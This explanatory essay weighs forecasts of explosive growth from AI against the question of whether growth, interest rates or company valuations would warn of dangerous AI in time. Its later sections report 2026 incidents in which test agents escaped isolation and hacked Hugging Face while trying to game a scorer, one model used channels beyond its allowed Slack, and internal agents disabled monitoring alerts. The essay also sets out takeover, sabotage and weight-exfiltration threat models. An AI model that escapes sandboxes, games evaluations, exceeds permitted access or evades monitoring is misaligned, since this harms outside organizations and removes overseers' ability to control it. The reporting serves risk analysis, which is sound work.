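The historical record supports this argument, but it contains no technology that could help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train its workers, whereas a sufficiently capable model might do some of both, which would partly automate diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a hospital board still has to approve the new design. That reply is fair for hospitals but weaker for a new firm with no old departments to reorganize. Asked whether AGI might eventually bring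 growth of 10% a year, they answer "maybe", but say it is far from clear how.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks whether world economic growth could speed up to 30% a year, about ten times the average rate since 1900. His longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), finds a precedent in most of the last 10,000 years, when extra output supported a larger population, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output further, so growth sped up. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an owner can spend profits on more AI workers but not on more people. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

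Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments of their own. In the first, they make Davidson's loop precise by writing output as A × K^β, where A is now the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (including AI workers), and β measures how much output rises when K does. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find as research goes on, they calculate that growth accelerates if β is above 0.68, so doubling the machines would have to multiply output by only about 1.6.

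Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000, assuming that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy that saved and invested 20% of its output could increase its AI workforce fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of expert estimates, the machine would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save 100% of its output. That is impossible, so explosive growth would have to wait for cheaper hardware. They assume that hardware prices halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

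The third argument uses the bottleneck formula itself. If AI automates 90% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises a hundredfold. Growth is explosive during that increase unless it takes much longer than about a decade, even though people still do a tenth of all tasks.

Whether growth counts as explosive depends so much on its speed that Erdil and Besiroglu draw different conclusions from the same numbers. When they discuss misalignment, they suppose that people keep 25% of tasks because nobody trusts AI with them, and that the elasticity is only one third. They call it quite plausible that this would block explosive growth. When they discuss consumers who prefer human therapists or teachers, they calculate that the same two numbers allow an eightfold rise in output, and say this would be explosive if it took less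 than a decade. (With compound growth, it would have to take less than eight years.) Overall, they conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything.

GATE simulates the whole sequence in one model. Investment buys computing power and better software, which let AI perform a growing share of tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model includes bottlenecks of the kind described above, and users can strengthen them by assuming that workers who lose their jobs never find new ones. It holds technology outside AI constant, which biases its growth projections downward.

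But GATE assumes that, with enough computing power, AI eventually automates every task. In place of firms, courts and regulators, it has a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who directs all investment to make people as well off as possible. Epoch AI describes this as a benchmark with few market frictions. Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy similarly ignores the lag between developing AI and deploying it. Its median estimate is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Simulations like these can show what would happen if the obstacles between capability and economic transformation were removed, but not whether they will be.

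Both sides therefore accept that scarce tasks hold back growth. They disagree about whether AI will take over the last of those tasks, and whether that will take years or decades. Early data may not settle this. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year and can produce unlimited output on each, the elasticity is 0.5, and workers move freely between the remaining tasks. Output grows by about 2% in the first year. Growth is still only 4% in the year the share of tasks left to workers falls from 50% to 49%, but it reaches 23% when the share falls from 10% to 9%, and passes 30% two years later. For half a century, the statistics would seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor, even though the pace of automation was constant throughout.

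Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, expect weak links to last a long time. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses American data to explain why automation has raised growth. They find that machine productivity on any given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, so automating a task moves it from a slowly improving worker to a quickly improving machine. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth.

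Jones and Tonetti's projections for AI vary greatly with the scenario, and they warn that their numbers are preliminary. In one scenario, quoted in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post whose author expects at least 30% by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which runaway growth is still possible despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

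### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

Most growth forecasts combine a guess about AI with a guess about how the economy will respond. Karger and colleagues separated the two in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of US economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. A capability counts only if AI can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that law, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI might delay adoption.

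The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045 to 2049. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. Each respondent gave a low and a high estimate, meant to contain the true figure 80% of the time, and the last column shows the median of each for every group.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid AI progress | Range after rapid progress |
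|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

None of these medians is close to 30%, or even to the 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of being the best description of 2030. Growth of 3.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

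That is a small gain for machines that can do most things better than people. In the bottleneck formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers not moving to other tasks, AI could produce this gain by taking over a fifth of tasks. The median economist must therefore expect that people will still do most of the work AI could do, or that something else will cancel much of the gain. Economists mentioned both in their written explanations. Some pointed to the decades that passed before earlier technologies raised productivity, and to the time it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. Others mentioned aging populations and wars, or doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth when none ever has. Economists also expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% in 2025 to 55% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, which would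 reduce output unless machines made up for the missing workers.

The survey has some weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this changed little. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the effects of machines like these, and an economist's knowledge of past growth may be a poor guide if the machines can do most of the work. The economists' own range, from 1% to 7%, suggests that they recognize this uncertainty.

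### What an impact date mixes together

Suppose two forecasters both predict that AI will transform the economy in 2050. One expects developers to build a sufficiently capable system in 2028, then allows 22 years to build robots and power plants, pass new laws and reorganize firms. The other expects no such system until 2045 but thinks the world will adopt it in five years. A laboratory deciding when to have its safeguards ready would need only the date when each forecaster expects a capable system. Those dates are 17 years apart, and the laboratory couldn't infer them from the shared prediction of 2050.

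The survey suggests that this problem arises in practice. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. The rapid scenario already assumed capable robots at the price of human labor. Experts still disagreed about how many robots and chips people would build, what the law would allow, and how firms and workers would respond. When two experts give different dates for an impact-defined milestone, the most likely reason is that they disagree about questions like these.

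The date of an economic transformation can also change even if AI models don't. It would come sooner if a government approved AI doctors tomorrow, and later if a shortage of electrical transformers delayed new data centers by three years.

The weak links that delay growth don't necessarily delay harm. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can be very harmful when everything else depends on it. Its example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The attacker needs chips and electricity to run the model, but doesn't need robots, a regulator's permission or reorganized firms. A misaligned system with the same skill and an internet connection wouldn't need them either.

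## Would economic growth warn of dangerous AI in time?

A misaligned system that could hack a bank or a virology lab from inside a data center might do so in a year of ordinary economic growth. Yet people often expect growth to warn of dangerous AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) rejects an argument he reports hearing, that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding something to world output. If that argument were sound, governments could safely wait for growth statistics before taking drastic measures.

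### Two effects, two delays

Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day a misaligned system seizes power, but he thinks it will probably come earlier, perhaps when developers deploy the system or finish training it. It could come years before that if weaker AI has already made the risk harder to reduce. He expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single date.

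Kokotajlo starts from the claim that faster growth and an AI-caused point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Something else could in principle speed up the world economy, but he doubts that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing will do so within about 20 years. Each effect requires certain capabilities and follows them after some delay. Anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together therefore has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are about the same length. He compares using growth to predict AI to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

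Suppose that in 2028 developers build AI that could transform the economy, but firms take six years to adopt it widely enough to raise growth. A more capable, misaligned system appears in 2030 and brings about the point of no return a year later. Growth then picks up in 2034, three years too late, even though the economically useful system came first. If the dangerous system appeared in 2040 instead, fast growth would give people seven years of warning. Statisticians would need some of that time to confirm that growth had changed, and governments would need some to decide what to do.

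The argument shows that the point of no return and the acceleration of growth can happen at different times, but not which comes first. Kokotajlo admits this, and allows that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that it will probably come before. To support that, he needs reasons to think that dangerous AI is easier to build than AI that transforms the economy, cheaper to use, or quicker to take effect.

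### Why danger might come first

Kokotajlo's essay lists scenarios of all three kinds. Some depend on skills. Developers may find it easier to build an AI that is good at politics or war than one that can speed up the whole world economy, and they have been surprised before by which skills came easily. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures. Destruction may also take less skill than production. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2020 dozens of actors could cause an existential catastrophe, but none could raise world growth to something like 9% a year. This supports his claim that the two abilities are distinct, but it is weaker evidence about timing, since those actors have been able to cause a catastrophe for years without doing so.

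A misaligned system might need only modest skill, because it could neutralize the people who would stop it instead of defeating an army. In 2020, Kokotajlo described those people as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. If the safety method used to train the system had failed, the system would only have to support the respected experts who already believed the method had worked. Neutralizing opposition becomes harder as more people take the risk seriously.

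In other scenarios, the dangerous AI is too expensive to change the economy much. An AI has to be cheaper than office workers to replace them across the economy, but one that secretly directs a political faction could be worth running at $1 million a day. In one of Kokotajlo's stories, a government requisitions a country's major computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. No firm would pay that much for clerical work, so the economy hardly changes, even though the AGI is clever enough to talk its way past its opponents.

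In the last group, AI could become dangerous before it had time to affect economic growth noticeably. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, while a manufacturer might need longer than that to design a robot, test it and build the factory. Rival powers in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market, which would delay its effect on growth but not its military use. Or AI might speed up research so much that developers would build several better generations, one of them dangerous, before the first economically useful tools had spread.

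Kokotajlo is right that having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but a critic could list just as many ways for growth to come first, such as a cheap model that does most office work but has no political skill. Kokotajlo's strongest scenarios are those about cost and speed, because they apply even if a single system has all the skills. Mass automation needs low prices and millions of willing buyers, whereas a takeover may need only one copy and one careless operator.

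### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated to 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He thinks the peoples Europe colonized had passed their point of no return by 1700, long before world output figures would have alarmed anyone.

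Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. He isn't sure what would correspond to a failure of AI alignment, though he suggests several candidates, including the American Revolution and corporations that outgrew governments. He thinks people could find historical cases that fit AI better. He also says he takes seriously an objection to the precedent from Christiano, whose rival view is described below.

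World output is also the least sensitive measure an observer could have chosen. By the Maddison Project's estimates, Britain's population grew from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. Because output depended mainly on the number of workers, this was a sign of change well before 1850. But Spain, which conquered Mexico, grew hardly any faster in those two centuries than before. National figures would therefore have given some warning about Britain and almost none about Spain, so Kokotajlo's precedent is weaker than he first presented it but still holds.

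### Christiano's slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition requires growth of about 19% a year, at least six times the present rate. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used "slow" only for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries.

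Christiano expects a slow takeoff, for reasons given in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion in which Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds." Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on growth and military power. He expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly because developers try to make it useful. He does not think chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have built nothing, are a counterexample, because evolution did not select them for usefulness.

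According to Kokotajlo, Christiano later added that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy a model, and the economy could speed up, in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. This is the best reply to the argument about delays because, if it is right, adoption need not be slow. It is convincing for software that firms can deploy quickly, but less so for anything that needs a new factory.

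Yudkowsky predicts that the economy will grow at about 5% a year until a misaligned AI suddenly kills everyone. He argues that 95% of the technology needed for some impact may not produce even 10% of that impact. For example, if people can already design a vaccine in a day, an AI that designs one in an hour makes little difference, because testing and approval take nearly all the time. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to avoid being caught, but it might act once it could hide everything, so the last small improvement could bring most of the harm. His prediction of sudden extinction depends on an AI being able to build microscopic machines, which many people doubt, but his point about vaccines does not.

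*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post, argues that very powerful AI tools could exist without making everybody rich if governments keep AI out of housing and medicine. It also raises the question of which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not.

Growth can also jump even when AI improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 2%. Total growth is 2.9% in the first year, 10.7% in the second, 81% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. The economy doubles within a year without ever having taken four years to double, so this is not a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.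 If the AI part merely doubled each year, total growth would reach 19% only in the ninth year, which would give a long warning. (Both cases ignore bottlenecks, which would slow the total.)

Even if Christiano is right about growth, the warning might not come in time. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, but this doesn't specify when the point of no return occurs. Kokotajlo's story of the $10,000-an-hour AGI meets Christiano's definition, yet the point of no return passes before either doubling.

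Another version of Kokotajlo's essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, answers the further objection that AI should cause some extra growth before it causes a point of no return, because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause one. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, say 30%, and that those tasks could easily include the ones needed for one route to catastrophe.

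His figure of 30% of tasks may be too low, which would strengthen his reply. In the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI work on 30% of tasks multiplies output by 1.4 if workers stay where they are and by 2.0 if they move to the remaining tasks. Spread over ten years and added to ordinary growth, that is 6% to 10% a year. Only the upper end passes the 9% that Kokotajlo counts as noticeable, and neither would if automation took 20 years. AI might have to automate half of all tasks before growth looked extraordinary, which would leave more time for some dangerous combination of skills to appear.

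### What growth statistics miss

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that growth in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for changes in prices, is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. A good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 10% adds two percentage points to GDP growth. Real GDP therefore doesn't measure how much an economy can do. As a good becomes abundant, its price usually falls, and its share of spending often falls too, so a technology's biggest successes may have very little weight in that average.

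If AI made translation a thousand times more plentiful while people kept spending 1% of their budgets on it, the measured effect on real output would depend on how statisticians valued the new translations. With continuously updated weights, output would rise by about 7% in total, or 0.7 percentage points a year over a decade. With all the new translations valued at the original price, output would be eleven times higher. Neither figure is a mistake, but someone watching only the first would hardly notice the thousandfold improvement.

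Trammell's main objection is that real GDP growth can slow even when a new product makes people better off. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the supply grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, which become available to more people at only 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music as well, but as they gradually shift their spending to music, GDP growth falls toward 1%. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. GDP is still useful for comparing rich countries with poor ones, or most countries today with what they were a century ago, but it is a poor guide to which of several possible technological futures has arrived.

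Reorganizing around a new technology can delay the measured gains and even reduce output at first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer may initially lower output and employment. A fall in growth could then be an early sign of transformative AI, or equally of an ordinary recession.

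Measuring growth also takes time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, then revises it for years as tax records and fuller surveys come in. These revisions often change a quarter's annualized growth rate by half a percentage point or more.

Even a very useful technology could change growth by only that much. Suppose an AI system would raise output by 20% if every firm used it, and the share of firms using it rises by 2 percentage points a year. It adds 0.02 × 20%, or 0.4 points, to annual growth. Suppose also that growth ordinarily varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that a statistician knows what the average would be without AI. To distinguish the extra 0.4 points from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors, the statistician needs (2 × 1.5 / 0.4)² years of data, or about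 56 years, while every firm would have adopted the system after 50.

If firms adopted the same system at 10 percentage points a year, it would add 2 points to growth, and two or three years of data would be enough to detect the effect. Growth figures are therefore a reasonable warning sign for AI that spreads quickly but nearly useless for AI that spreads slowly. Data on particular occupations or firms might show the effect sooner, but they would still only cover AI where people use it, not what it could do elsewhere.

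### Interest rates

Financial prices reflect what investors expect, so they could in principle give an earlier warning than growth. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Real rates therefore have an advantage over growth as a warning, because they should rise whether investors expect a good outcome or a bad one.

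A standard approximation shows the logic:

real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, and one more point in the yearly chance of extinction raises it by one. The approximation leaves out uncertainty, which makes cautious people save more and so lowers the rate.

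Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found little sign of such expectations when they wrote. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after being below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a real rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

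Real interest rates, however, are a poor measure of small probabilities. A bond that repays in 30 years is worthless to its owner if everyone is dead by then, and nearly worthless if everything has become free. If investors come to believe that one of these outcomes has probability q, and change no other belief, the bond's price falls to 1 − q times its old value. The table shows how much its yearly rate would rise.

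| Chance of extinction or complete abundance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

Even a one-in-four chance of such outcomes would raise interest rates by less than the 30-year rate rose between March and December 2022, when central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. Low rates are fair evidence that investors did not think such outcomes more likely than not, but very weak evidence about whether they saw a 10% chance, which most people would regard as an emergency. If people went on living comfortably for ten years after a point of no return, investors would have no reason to save less for those years.

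Economists also dispute the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it came as new medicines that people could buy only in 2050, for example, they might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets also rises, from 6% to over 20%. In that model, someone who took low bond yields as a sign of slow growth would be wrong.

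The best evidence on how bonds respond to AI comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the expected date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier. The pattern held when they dropped any three releases, and when they controlled for economic surprises and other news.

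Investors seem to respond to AI, but yields fall, whereas Chow and colleagues would expect them to rise if faster AI progress meant more growth or more danger. Using a simple model with γ equal to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) by 0.098 points. If these effects lasted, 30 releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by almost 3 points, which means that chance must have been at least that high to begin with. Such large effects are hard to believe, so either the falls in yields partly reversed later or the simple model is wrong.

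Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternative explanations. Good news about AI could shift wealth to people who own shares, leaving less for the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. Rich owners of AI companies might save most of their gains and buy bonds with them. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, which Howard Kung and James Paron explore in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish among these explanations with their data. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a complication by studying open models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to run. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary of this line of work, yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones.

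By March 2026, Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates. Halperin, one of the economists who proposed interest rates as a signal, discussed why in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The signal may be worth studying, but a government could not sensibly use it to decide when to act, because economists disagree about which way rates would move.

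### Valuations, revenue and a year of growth

Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI companies is a significantly better guide than world output. Investors can raise a company's value on the day it demonstrates a new model, years before the model changes how hospitals or banks work. Spending on data centers also reflects expectations about the future. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that investment in AI by the large US technology firms implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty.

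A company's valuation is an estimate of its future profit. Andrews and Farboodi chose to study bonds partly because a share price can move when investors change either the payments they expect from the company or how much they value future payments. A lawsuit or a new competitor can also move it. If three companies built equally dangerous models and competed their prices down to cost, none of them might be worth much. Investors also can't price a capability that a company has kept secret or has not yet discovered in its own model.

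Revenue is less speculative, since customers have already paid, and it can rise before firms finish reorganizing. But it is still too small to show up clearly in GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, a laboratory's annual sales of $100 billion would equal a third of 1% of output, and most of that would not count toward GDP directly. When a bank buys AI services, statisticians treat them as an input to banking, and GDP rises only if the bank produces more with them. Building a data center does count as investment, though imported chips are subtracted. A construction boom can therefore raise growth before the models have done any useful work. Growth can also fall when the building stops, even if the models are improving faster than ever.

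Suppose that in one year an economy grows by 2.5%, output per hour rises by 2%, AI companies triple their revenue, and new models complete tasks ten times as long as the old ones could. Narayanan and Kapoor could take these figures as evidence that useful technologies spread slowly. Christiano could take them as the early part of a slow takeoff, with much faster growth to follow. Kokotajlo could say that the year before a point of no return might look like this. To choose between these accounts, someone would need to know how much output would have grown without AI, how much of the AI revenue replaced other spending, and whether the longer tasks included any that a takeover would require. They might learn the last of these by testing the models, but not from the growth figures.

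## Can AI be dangerous inside a laboratory before it changes the economy?

A developer can test a new model for dangerous skills weeks or months before any customer uses it. Its staff may also use the model for work during that time, so a misaligned model could do harm even then. In 2026, several models under test did things their developers had tried to prevent, including breaking into other organizations' computers. The damage was small, but these are the best real cases for checking whether AI can be dangerous before it changes the economy.

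### What a model can reach at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's progress into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, outside people and organizations get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

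During research, the model works in a sandbox, a closed software environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on them to behave as intended. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox, so that it can find the weaknesses first. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), OpenAI concedes that even several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model will stay inside.

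Internal deployment removes many of these limits. Employees can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. It says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

Far more people use a model after its release, but they can't normally connect it to the developer's own systems. A model deployed internally may run in fewer places and still have access to the computers on which the developer builds its next model.

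In METR's example of sabotage by AGI systems, institutions first had to give the systems work and access. A single developer can meet that prerequisite within its own infrastructure before anyone else adopts the model.

### Why danger could come first

A developer has its strongest model before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues think such periods have become shorter. They cite three weeks of testing for GPT-5, which is how long outside testers had the model, and acknowledge that OpenAI may have been testing it for longer.

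The gap between a laboratory's internal model and public models depends on the length of the laboratory's lead and the pace of progress. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months, a six-week lead means the internal model can complete tasks about a quarter longer than any public model can, and a six-month lead means tasks nearly three times as long. If the internal model also doubled the speed of research, so that task length doubled every two months, a six-month lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

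Still, six weeks or six months is short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take. The private stage therefore adds little to the delay between a dangerous model and faster economic growth, unless the developer withholds the model.

Developers have reasons to keep some models from general release. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. Anthropic said it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that some people doubted the danger, but that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined a project to repair the flaws Mythos had found, and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called an urgent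 meeting of bank leaders. Their reaction is decent evidence that the skill was real, although a company might also join such a project to get early access. The benefit of the repairs would hardly show in growth figures, because preventing a break-in adds nothing to output.

A model's work inside the laboratory matters as much as how long it stays there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because companies use their best systems to decide how to train the next ones. A misaligned model with that job could corrupt a successor's training data or the tests meant to catch the successor's faults. Delaney and colleagues add that a model might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Employees could also misuse the model, especially if they have a version without the usual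 safety filters.

In the sabotage case, the damage might not appear until customers were using the successor. Someone who dated the danger from that damage would think it began after the successor's release, although it began earlier, with a model that no customer ever used.

There is a good case that a model is easier to control inside a laboratory, where the staff know more about it than anyone else and can switch it off. OpenAI says that its "Control Room" can halt the output of research runs within 35 seconds of a stop command. Nobody could recall a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) suggested that companies might run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than their products, but called this speculative because outsiders could see so little. OpenAI's account suggests that at least one company now has substantial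 constraints on its internal systems.

However, these controls, including the 35-second stop, depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that the company can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points to a more direct weakness. He notes that OpenAI itself reported in October that internally deployed agents, which are models working through a series of actions on their own, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

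### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents escaped and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

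Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score and did not appear to be targeting Hugging Face's customers. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to tests of this kind.

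OpenAI first named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prerelease model, and later said that an internal research model with reduced safeguards was chiefly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* confirms that the more capable model had not been released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing to launch, was not involved.

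Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of an experimental model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and reported back when they met a restriction. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that this one often kept trying, and once posted on a public website although its instructions allowed it to use only Slack. OpenAI resumed limited use after adding a monitor that tracks entire sessions and can pause them.

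Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Meta has also disclosed that advanced models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

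On 20 September another OpenAI research model got onto the internet during training, even though the company had strengthened its isolation after July. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. California alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be true, because the person could have begun reviewing the alert well before anyone stopped the run.

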